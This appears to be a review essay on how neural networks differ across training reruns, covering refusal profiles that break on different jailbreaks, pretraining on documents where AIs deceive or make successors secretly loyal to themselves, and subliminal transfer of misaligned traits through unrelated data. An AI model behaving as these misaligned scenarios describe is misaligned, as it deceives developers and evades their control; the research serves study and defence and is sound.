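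The smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. Above a certain size, some networks did well and others failed, with few in between. As size increased further, the share of runs that did well gradually rose. An average score describes neither group well. If 60% of runs score 95% and the rest score 5%, the average is 59%, but no network scores 59%.

Training only one network at each size can also mislead. Researchers have long debated "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. On a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe with different seeds and found one seed whose scores jumped abruptly as the networks grew and another whose scores rose steadily. A team that trained only the first seed might have concluded that the ability requires a network of a particular size, even though the probability of success had been rising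 all along and smaller networks had sometimes succeeded.

Some critics argue that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each network by its error on the digit it predicts worst, which varies smoothly, and still found the two groups.

A similar split appeared in grammar. To turn "The dog that has barked will eat" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A network that always moves the first auxiliary verb would move "has" instead. The training questions fitted both rules, so only new sentences could show which rule a network had learned. Of 80 six-layer networks trained on one mixture of text, most got every new question right and some got every one wrong. Three-layer networks trained on the same mixture clustered around 70%, apparently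 because they were too small to learn either rule consistently, so in this case the outcome of a single run was harder to predict for the larger networks.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis had reported this kind of clustering in 2024, in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They found that the mixture of simple and complex sentences in the training data influences which rule a network learns. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that more sentences with embedded clauses make the correct rule more likely. But even when all the relevant sentences had embedded clauses, the networks trained from some seeds learned the wrong rule.

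For larger models, they used a substitute for reruns that took less compute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. This is closer to a fork than to a rerun, because the other layers keep what they learned in pretraining. When 10% of the text was multiple-choice questions, the 80 smaller networks split into two groups. One scored near zero because its networks had not learned to answer in the required form, and the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or better. The larger model scored at about the level of guessing or better with every seed. Training loss, the error on the training text, did not split the same way, so a developer could not have used it to identify which group a network was in.

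### A twin study of 270 networks

This literature also compares networks to twins, but these networks are trained separately. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a population of 270 small transformers. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) The networks cover 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay. Only the 15 networks within each combination are reruns of one another, made from five sets of initial weights and three data orders.

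In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 networks trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In training, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and proper nesting, while every invalid string failed both requirements. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but some accepted nearly all the new strings and others rejected nearly all of them, so they had learned different rules.

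One-layer networks never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and seed. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, consistently learned nesting. How much the seed matters therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

A few one-layer networks trained without weight decay instead judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it fails on half of the invalid ones. Other one-layer networks seemed to use the rule for a while during training and then drop it. Li and colleagues think that the rule survives from early in training and that the network has learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, tests on familiar inputs would miss the rule even though it still affects the network's behaviour on other inputs.

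The researchers also used the population to test whether a network's components predict its behaviour. Some attention heads tracked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But disabling the heads showed that some kinds had made the network less likely to apply the rule. Disabling them in one network would have shown only this effect, so the researchers needed many separately trained networks to discover that those with these heads tend to apply the rule.

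### Is variation between runs harmless?

Much of the variation between runs is arguably unimportant, because a finite test can exaggerate how much networks differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* showed this with fine-tuned BERT models. For the same paper, Keller Jordan also trained a small image classifier from scratch 60,000 times with the same recipe. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck.

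The reason is that the networks' errors were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of them recognised one difficult image and 60.7% recognised another. If success on one has nothing to do with success on the other, 0.362 × 0.607, or about 22.0%, should recognise both. The actual figure was 21.8%. Each test score is then like the total of many biased coin tosses. Jordan subtracts the variation that such tosses would produce to estimate how much the networks really differ:

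real variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test scores − Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n²]

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. Coin tosses alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149. The remaining real standard deviation is about 0.033 points.

The objection is convincing for average accuracy on familiar inputs, and it fits the small differences between Yamaguchi's three seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise attribute much of the variation they found in measures of gender bias to unreliable tests. But networks with equal averages can still differ on individual inputs. Nearly two-thirds of the runs got that first difficult image wrong, while the rest recognised it. A developer who cares about one particular request may therefore need reruns even if the average score is stable.

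Jordan also found that real differences grow when the test images are unlike the training images. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Among 50 such networks, we would expect at least two to differ by more than a point on sketches.

Li's bracket experiment is a much more extreme case. If each answer to the 1,000 new strings were an independent coin toss, the scores would have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, which is too small to produce one group near 0% and another with high scores. The networks had therefore learned different rules. Like Jordan, Zhao and colleagues accept that variation may be harmless on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Dispositions also affect behaviour in situations that training didn't cover, so stable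 benchmark scores are weak evidence that a rerun would produce the same dispositions.

### What reruns cost

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained their 3-billion-weight network on 16 A100 chips, a type of processor common in AI research. One run took two days and 23 hours, or 1,136 chip-hours. Their experiments at this size used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, so they repeated only the setting that mattered most to their conclusions and ran the others once.

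In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights ten times, on 210 billion tokens each time. These are the largest networks in the sets of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues survey. The computation in a run grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so one of these runs would need about 23 times as much computation as Yamaguchi's. That is some 26,000 A100-hours at the same efficiency, or about 16,000 on chips running at half their theoretical top speed. All ten runs would need ten times as many hours, yet 210 billion tokens is about 2% of the ten trillion or more that developers often use for current models. The ten networks' intermediate checkpoints are not public either, so outside researchers can't trace when the runs diverged.

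König and colleagues' remark that developers can train only once at the largest scale probably still describes normal practice. Developers can still compare that run with a forecast. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report from private conversations that laboratories use smaller runs to predict a large model's final loss and look for trouble if the run departs from the prediction. This would catch a failure like the loss spikes in PolyPythias, but not a network that had learned the wrong rule while its loss looked normal, as happened with the Qwen models.

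### Whether small networks predict large ones

If variation between small networks predicted variation between large ones, developers could save money by rerunning only the small ones. This looks promising for the ordinary course of training. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how much linguistic information the networks' activations contained during training, and the curves for different network sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

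Unusual runs are harder to predict. Both outliers occurred at the largest of the five sizes, and nothing in the 40 smaller runs indicated that they would occur. Van der Wal and colleagues used smaller networks to identify the outliers afterwards. They defined the stages of training from smaller runs and sorted the 410-million-weight checkpoints into those stages. This accounted for at least 96% of the variance in the ten networks' final scores, except when they used the smallest size. But two extreme runs out of ten can largely determine such a result. The method was also reliable only with checkpoints from the first 120,000 of 143,000 steps, by which time a developer has paid for most of the run.

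Variation between networks can grow or shrink with size, depending on what researchers measure. Larger networks reconverge more in their next-token predictions, and more of them can add long numbers. But attention heads recur less reliably in deeper networks, and in the grammar experiment the smaller networks formed one middling group while the larger ones split into two opposite groups. A developer can't assume that a disposition that varies among small networks will be stable among large ones, or the reverse.

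Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work on memorisation, the tendency of a language model to repeat passages of its training data word for word. That work found that checkpoints saved partway through a large model's training predicted what it would finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models did. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict which passages a large model will memorise without training it.

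### The case for studying training itself

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research concentrates too much on finished networks. When a model behaves badly, developers usually train it further or filter its outputs, and seldom ask why the behaviour developed. They want a science that could let developers predict a property before a training run finishes, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design recipes that reliably produce the intended properties. So far, they say, developers routinely predict only loss.

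On one account, checkpoints show how a behaviour develops and when a developer could still intervene, and they can also correct a mistaken explanation of the finished network. For example, some image classifiers contain neurons that respond to only one kind of object, and researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how the classifiers work. Later experiments found that the neurons harm performance, and a study of training explained them as leftovers from an early stage. Without checkpoints, researchers could easily mistake such leftovers for something the network needs.

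Comparing runs with different seeds helps researchers decide what a theory of the training recipe should explain. It should account for findings that hold across seeds, but a finding that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a claim that a particular neuron detects a particular grammatical relation. Other work has found that the general mechanism for a task can be consistent between checkpoints and model sizes while the individual neurons that carry it out change, so the mechanism is the better thing to explain.

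They also answer several objections. One is that training is too random for theory, to which they reply that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to deal successfully with random processes. Another is that safety problems are too urgent to wait for theory. They concede that developers need quick fixes, but argue that the same failures keep returning because the fixes don't remove their causes. This second reply is harder to assess. The evidence that safety training is brittle is strong, but nobody can compare quick fixes with a theory that prevents the failures, because no such theory exists yet.

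Data attribution tries to identify which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. One method reshuffles the data and retrains, which measures an example's average effect across runs. Another keeps the actual run fixed and measures the example's effect on that particular network. The results can differ because later examples have more influence. An example that happened to come last in one run may have a large effect on that network even if its average effect across runs is very small.

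## Refusal behaviour across reruns of the same training

The complete reruns described so far left out post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) added it by giving networks from repeated pretraining runs the same safety training. They then compared which harmful requests each network refused. (A jailbreak is a prompt meant to draw an answer to a request that a model should refuse.)

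The pretrained networks came from DataDecide, a public collection with three runs of each of 25 recipes. Each network has about a billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The recipes differ only in their pretraining data, and the three runs of a recipe differ only in the seed. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 networks twice, which gave 150 models. Like Lu and colleagues, they used supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then preference training. The two post-trainings of each network used the same examples in a different order.

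Every model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, for nearly ten million responses in total. A classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's profile is the list of its 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. Two models have similar profiles if they tend to refuse the same prompts.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model answers a prompt half the time in the long run, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Even two exact copies of a model would therefore have slightly different measured profiles, and their correlation would be below 1. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

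1. Split each model's 20 answers to every prompt into two sets of ten, and compute the correlation h between the two resulting profiles.
2. Estimate the model's reliability, which is how well two profiles of 20 answers from the same model would correlate: ρ = 2h / (1 + h).
3. Divide the measured correlation r between models a and b by their combined reliability: corrected r = r / √(ρₐρ_b).

For example, if each model's two halves correlate at 0.895, its reliability is about 0.945. A measured correlation of 0.930 between two such models becomes 0.930 / 0.945, or about 0.984.

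The team checked this method on 12 of the models, which they post-trained a second time from the same pretrained networks, with the examples in the same order. They changed only how the processors divided up the work. The measured profiles of each model and its repeat had an average correlation of 0.945. After correction, the average was 0.9999, as expected for models that behave alike.

### Which requests a model refuses, and how often

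The last column of this table covers the prompts that one model answers at least nine times in ten. It shows the share of those prompts that the other model also answers that often.

| What two models share | Average corrected correlation | Range over pairs | Reliably answered by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, post-trained twice | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 | 75.0% |
| The recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 | 60.9% |
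| Neither | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 | 58.7% |

The averages followed this order for all 25 recipes. Moving to another run of the same recipe lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Before the experiment, the team predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

Models from different runs seldom behave in completely opposite ways. In an average pair from the same recipe, there are about seven prompts that one model answers at least 90% of the time and the other answers at most 10% of the time. Models that share a pretraining run almost never differ this much.

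The models agree partly because some requests are easier for any model to refuse. The team could remove this part of the agreement for 1,212 of the prompts, each of which combines one of 300 requests with one of 91 phrasings. For each model, they subtracted the general effect of the request and of the phrasing. The remaining correlations were 0.946 for models that share a run, 0.421 for models that share only a recipe and 0.365 for models that share neither. Much of the 0.811 therefore reflects difficulties shared by all the models.

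The outlier was a recipe whose developers kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its models had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models from other recipes. Sufficiently unusual pretraining data can evidently have a large effect on which requests a model refuses.

A profile is also distinctive enough to identify the run behind it. Given one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs, the team matched all 75 of the other models to the correct run. A random set of 50 prompts was enough to do this 98% of the time. When the team left a run out of the reference set, they identified its recipe for only 24 of 50 models, though guessing would have identified about two.

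Chang and colleagues computed each model's average non-refusal rate. Differences between recipes accounted for 49% of the variance between models, differences between runs of the same recipe for 32%, and post-training for 19%.

These findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't reflect the overall answer rate, and an average doesn't reflect which prompts the model answers. Suppose model A answers three requests 10%, 40% and 70% of the time. Model B answers them 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, so its average is 10 points higher but its correlation with A is 1. Model C answers them 70%, 40% and 10% of the time, so it has the same average as A but a correlation with A of −1. Similarly, a change of recipe can make a model more or less likely to answer requests in general, while a new run mainly changes which requests it answers.

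The finding about overall rates is less certain. The 95% interval for the recipe's share of the variation runs from 12% to 70%. With a second classifier, the shares were 23% for the recipe, 49% for the run and 28% for post-training. On harmless prompts, which models sometimes refuse, the shares were 12%, 72% and 16%. Chang and colleagues therefore make no firm claim about which source of variation is largest for harmful prompts.

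The finding about individual requests held with both classifiers, but the main classifier often mistook refusals for answers. It estimated the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which a manual audit lowered to 28%. To check that these errors had not produced the finding, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. By their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 between models from the same run and 0.479 between models from different runs.

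### Repeating a run from its own seed

A new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so the comparison above can't show which one makes the runs differ, or whether numerical noise would be enough. To find out, the team repeated one original pretraining run twice using the same seed, and confirmed that the initial weights matched the original exactly. They also trained two partial reruns, each combining the initial weights of one original run with the data order of another. Each rerun took about four days on eight H200 chips, and the team post-trained each resulting network four times.

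Numerical noise separated the runs immediately. In a short test of three runs from this seed, nearly every block of weights differed by a few parts per million after the first step. After 100 steps, the distance between two runs was about 2% of the size of the weights. In the first full rerun, the distance from the original was 86% of the usual distance between runs with different seeds by step 2,500, and 94% at the end of training (step 69,369). The noise probably came from processors adding numbers in a varying order, though the team did not isolate the cause. The reruns ended with normal scores on standard benchmarks, so their ordinary performance would not have revealed how far they had moved.

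For the recipe in question, the models' refusals compared as follows:

| What the pretrained networks share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The recipe, initial weights and data order | 0.844 |
| The recipe only | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed therefore recovered only about 18% of the agreement that comes from sharing a run. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the first rerun correlated almost as strongly with the two original runs that had other seeds (0.827 and 0.829) as with the run it repeated (0.839). On harmless prompts, same-seed pairs agreed less than new-seed pairs (0.819 against 0.851).

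A change of equipment does not explain the result. The original run used another organisation's machines, and both reruns used the team's own. The correlation between the two reruns was 0.851, not detectably higher than the 0.839 between the first rerun and the original.

The partial reruns gave no sign that the initial weights or the data order matters by itself. The average correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The 95% intervals for these differences extend less than 0.01 either way, but they account only for the choice of prompts. When the team estimated the uncertainty by leaving out one pretrained network at a time, the standard errors were 0.04 to 0.05, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The interval around 0.844 also accounts only for the choice of prompts.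 That figure comes from two repetitions of a single seed, and another seed might give a different result.

Post-training is far less sensitive to numerical noise. The 12 repeated post-trainings used to check the correction also had the same seed and reproduced the original refusals almost perfectly. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks withstand much larger disturbances than untrained ones.

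### Which networks resemble identical twins

Chang and colleagues call two models "MZ twins" (monozygotic twins) if they come from one pretrained network, which makes them branches of a late fork. Same-seed reruns are more like human twins, because they start with identical weights and then go through all of pretraining separately. They also receive the same data in the same order, so their experience is more alike than that of any human twins.

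In this comparison, the networks that most resemble identical twins have a correlation of 0.844, and networks that share only a recipe have one of 0.814. Taking the label "MZ twins" literally would therefore mislead a reader into thinking that an identical start leads to nearly identical refusals. The result is closer to the experiments on clonal fish, which became different individuals in nearly identical tanks. Neither correlation can be used in Falconer's formulas, which need the correlation of one trait across many pairs of twins rather than of many prompts within a pair.

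### An internal signal behind the differences

The team also looked inside the models for a cause that sustains these differences. At a chosen layer, they subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. This gives a direction associated with refusal, and each prompt can be scored by how far its activations lie along it. The directions nearly coincided for models from the same pretraining run (average cosine 0.95) but were almost perpendicular for models from different runs (−0.02), so a direction measured in one network can't simply be reused in a rerun.

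The researchers then took 12 pairings of models from different runs. At a later layer, they put the two models' values on a common scale and replaced the first model's value on every prompt with the second's. This raised the agreement between the two models' profiles about halfway from the level usual between runs to the level usual within a run, while the first model's overall refusal rate hardly changed. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before.

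Roughly half of the difference between two runs therefore passes through a single number for each prompt, at least in this recipe.

### The content of post-training

The two post-trainings differed only in the order of their examples, so the near-perfect agreement between models from one run does not show that post-training has little influence on which requests a model refuses. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples, about 13% of the conversations, with the same number from other public sources, and kept the number of refusals of harmful requests the same.

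Across the two sets of safety examples, models from the same pretraining run then had a correlation of only 0.558, and models from different runs had 0.470. The team had predicted a correlation above 0.811 for models from the same run, and they now limit their conclusion to cases where post-training stays fixed. Within the new set, the original pattern returned, with correlations of 0.966 for the same run and 0.788 for different runs. The new examples also cut the non-refusal rate for this recipe from 49% to 25%.

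Most of the disagreement across the two sets came from one source of test prompts, which also supplied some of the safety examples the team removed. On the remaining prompts, models from one run still had a correlation of 0.821. The effect of changing safety examples may therefore depend heavily on how closely they resemble the test prompts.

Older studies disagree about whether the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed matters more. Chang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhong and colleagues, which found that a new fine-tuning seed changed predictions on a task more than a new pretraining seed did. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds an output layer with random initial weights, whereas the post-training in the refusal experiment added no new weights. But two studies from 2022 found that measures of social bias did shift with the pretraining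 seed, and Itzhak and colleagues reported in 2025 that cognitive biases in language models depend more on the pretrained network than on the instructions used to fine-tune it. Which seed matters more seems to depend on the behaviour and the kind of fine-tuning, so the BERT result is a poor guide to refusals.

### Comparing recipes by their refusals

Researchers might train one model on each of two data sets and compare their average refusal rates to see which data set leads to safer models. Chang and colleagues tested how reliable this is by treating the average of all six models from a recipe as the correct value. Comparing one model from each recipe put the two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, and still did so 14.8% of the time when the recipes were at least 2 points apart.

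A single model gives only an imprecise estimate of its training recipe's average. The table gives the standard error of a recipe's measured average, in percentage points on the classifier's scale.

| Pretraining runs | Post-trainings of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 |

The recipes' true averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the error from using one model is as large as the differences researchers would be trying to detect. By the standard-error formula given earlier, reducing the error to 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs.

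Post-training two separately pretrained networks once each gives a more precise estimate than post-training one network four times. It also takes more compute, which may matter to a team with a limited budget, because pretraining a network took about 745 chip-hours and post-training one took about 30.

### Testing a retrained successor

Suppose a developer thoroughly tests a model's refusals, then trains a successor with the same recipe and post-training. The old test gives a rough idea of the successor's overall refusal rate. With a standard error of 3.44 points for each model, the two models' rates would typically differ by about 5 points. The test is a worse guide to particular requests, since the successor would reliably answer only about 61% of the prompts its predecessor reliably answered, and it would have failures of its own.

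Testing the successor only on its predecessor's failures would also be misleading. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that one model answered most often and gave them to another. They used half of the first model's answers to select the prompts and the other half to measure its answer rate, so that chance in the selection would not inflate that rate. A model from another run of the recipe answered these prompts about 7% less often than the first model did. For a second post-training of the same network, the drop was under 1%. A retrained model can therefore appear safer on its predecessor's failures without being safer overall. A fair test would repeat the original broad set of prompts and run a new search for failures.

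These figures are for reruns in which the developer changes nothing. Companies usually change the data between models, and the results with different safety examples suggest that an old model's test results would then be a less reliable guide to the new one. Two models that pass the same test may also diverge later, as Lu and colleagues found when they put branches with similar refusal rates through identical preference training.

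It is unclear how far the figures apply to the much larger models that companies release. All the networks belong to one family and went through one post-training procedure. The difference between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe was 0.204 for networks with 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The team had predicted a steady decline with size but did not find one. When they counted harmful answers instead of non-refusals, the difference grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.165. Neither pattern is a sound basis for predicting the difference in a model hundreds of times larger.

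A more general difficulty is deciding when a retrained model counts as the same system. Vacslav Glukhov (2026) argues in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* that anyone who says two models are the same should state the standard of sameness. Neither tests nor weights supply one, since no finite set of tests covers every input and networks with different weights can behave identically. Some developers and regulators rely instead on control of the training process, but Glukhov points out that they still need a rule for when two runs have produced the same system.

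Glukhov offers no measurements, but the refusal experiment shows why the choice of rule matters. Two models from one recipe might count as the same if their overall refusal rates need only be within 10 points of each other, but as different if they must agree on individual requests. A rule based on the training process could hardly be stricter than requiring the same recipe, initial weights and data order. The same-seed reruns met that requirement, but their refusals differed nearly as much as those of runs with different seeds.

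## Retraining with one suspected cause changed

To find out what causes a disposition, researchers have to change the suspected cause and train again, with several seeds for each version of the recipe. They can add the cause, remove it, or move it to another stage of training, while keeping everything else the same.

The number of seeds they need depends on the size of the effect. If networks from one recipe have a standard deviation of s, and researchers train n networks of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

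SE = s√(2/n)

In the refusal experiment by Chang and colleagues, the standard error for a single model was 3.44 percentage points. With one model of each version, the difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so a real effect of 5 points could easily be measured as 0 or 10. Four models of each version would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points, just about enough to detect that effect. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 24 models of each version, but an effect of 30 points would be obvious from one pair.

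Using the same seed for both versions doesn't remove much of this variation, as the same-seed reruns in that experiment showed.

### Writing about AI in the pretraining data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether language models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. The team compared networks of 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text. Another 50 billion tokens of longer and better text followed, in a stage called midtraining. There were four main versions:

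- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever it says about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. Extra copies of the remaining documents filled the gap.
- **Misalignment documents:** unfiltered text plus about 1% of artificially generated documents in which AIs choose harmful actions.
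- **Alignment documents:** the same, except that the AIs choose acceptable actions.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI chooses between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team had generated documents about situations like those in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. It had generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so the answers to those show whether an effect extends to new situations.

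The table gives the percentage of questions on which each network chose the misaligned action. The last column is for networks that had also gone through post-training, with no added instruction about how to behave.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
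| Unfiltered + misalignment documents | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Unfiltered + alignment documents | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Filtered + alignment documents | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

A network that answers at random would score 50%. So would one that always picks the first option, because the team presented every question in both orders. The unfiltered network's score of 44.7% is close to 50%, so it is weak evidence that the network leans either way. The alignment documents produced a clear tendency, which also appeared on the textbook questions.

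All the networks received the same post-training, on about 2 million conversations and then about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the gap between the unfiltered network and the one with alignment documents from about 36 points to 22. When the team also told the networks to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 33.5% and 9.3% respectively. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about people misusing a model, whereas the test was mostly about AIs deceiving people or seeking power. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might narrow the gap further.

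### What one run of each version can support

Tice and colleagues trained each version with one seed. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000, and they say they could not afford repetitions. Their error bars come from asking the questions in eight formats, so they reflect sensitivity to wording, not variation between runs. The team cites work by van der Wal, Michaelov and others as evidence that training is stable across seeds. That work found stability in average performance and in the order of learning, which doesn't guarantee that a disposition will be stable.

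We can still calculate how much runs would have to vary for chance to explain each result. Two single runs of the same recipe will differ by more than about 2.8 standard deviations only one time in twenty. The standard deviation between runs would have to be about 13 points for the effect of the alignment documents (35.5 points) to fall within that range, 5 points for the effect of filtering (13.8 points), and only 2.2 points for the effect of the misalignment documents (6.1 points). Nobody has measured the standard deviation for this test. If it is close to the 3.44 points for refusals, the first effect is real, the second probably is, and the third could easily be chance.

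The network trained with both filtering and alignment documents is a partial replication. It needed its own pretraining run, and it also scored far below the matching network without the documents (4.2% against 30.9%).

The lack of repeated runs with different seeds matters most for the surprising results. After post-training, the network trained with misalignment documents chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered network did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, but one unusual run could produce the same result. The alignment documents also seemed to harm some abilities. The unfiltered network trained with these documents scored 74% on an easy science test, compared with 85% without them, but the filtered network trained with them scored 84%. The documents may do harm only alongside unfiltered text,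 or one run may have gone slightly wrong.

### Moving the documents to the end

The team also added the generated documents late in the unfiltered network's training. One variant received them only in midtraining, and another in a short extra stage after midtraining, where they made up half of the 1 billion tokens. Each variant used about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion in the version that had them throughout.

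| When the network received the alignment documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Late documents had the largest effect before post-training, but not after it. Late misalignment documents raised the rate to 67.2% or 73.5%, depending on the stage. After post-training, the rate for these networks was still about 45%, 10 points higher than for the unfiltered network.

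The late variants are forks of the unfiltered run, so the results might not hold for another pretraining run.

Lu and colleagues added 500 million tokens of safety text after about 500 billion tokens of training and found no clear effect on how well refusals survived. Tice and colleagues used almost the same proportions and found a very large effect. One likely reason for the difference is that many of their generated documents described the situations used in the test. They also tried fiction about admirable AIs in midtraining, which had a much smaller effect than the documents about specific dilemmas.

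### A trait that passes through unrelated data

In the second case, nobody could find the cause by reading the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Brodsky's IBM article, *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists, and the student came to prefer owls too.

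The effect also occurred with code and with worked solutions to mathematics problems. Students of a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, even though the solutions they had trained on looked correct.

The trait seemed to transfer only between closely related models. Numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed it to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cloud told Brodsky that subliminal learning occurs only when both models derive from the same base model.

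### The argument from shared initial weights

Cloud and colleagues also had a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on some unrelated input changes when each weight changes slightly. Then:

1. On the unrelated input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ.
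2. One training step that makes the student imitate those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size.
3. The overlap (dot product) between this change and the teacher's own change is η‖JΔ‖². A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, but never away from it.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and its output on the unrelated input is their sum. Training the teacher raised its first weight by 2, which also raised that output by 2. The student can match the teacher's output by raising both of its weights by 1. This reproduces half of the teacher's change to the first weight and adds a change to the second that the teacher never made. If the student had started from different weights, its first weight might have a different function, and matching the teacher's output would not necessarily give it the teacher's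 trait.

The argument covers a single small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run using small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise the digits. The student started from the same initial weights but was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that in this kind of set-up, the extra outputs carry information about the digits only because both groups of outputs depend on the same earlier layers.

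Over 100 seeds, the students recognised 55.3% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%. To remove the suspected cause, the researchers then subtracted any part of an update that pointed towards better digit recognition. Average accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. The subtracted part was tiny, with an average cosine of less than 0.01 between the update and the direction of better digit recognition, but it accounted for essentially all of the transfer. Each version was run with 100 seeds, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

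A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher doesn't always pick up the teacher's trait. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students from the same starting checkpoint to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. Students with one common image-recognition design picked up almost none of the confusion, while those with a simpler design picked up about 41% of it. The overlap in step 3 can be zero or nearly zero if the outputs the student copies barely depend on the weights behind the trait.

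### Varying initial weights, data order and data separately

Transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 failed, but the cause was unclear because the two models differ in architecture, data and initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still treated shared initial weights as a requirement for transfer, on the grounds that a student must share with its teacher the structures that turn a preference into a particular pattern of numbers.

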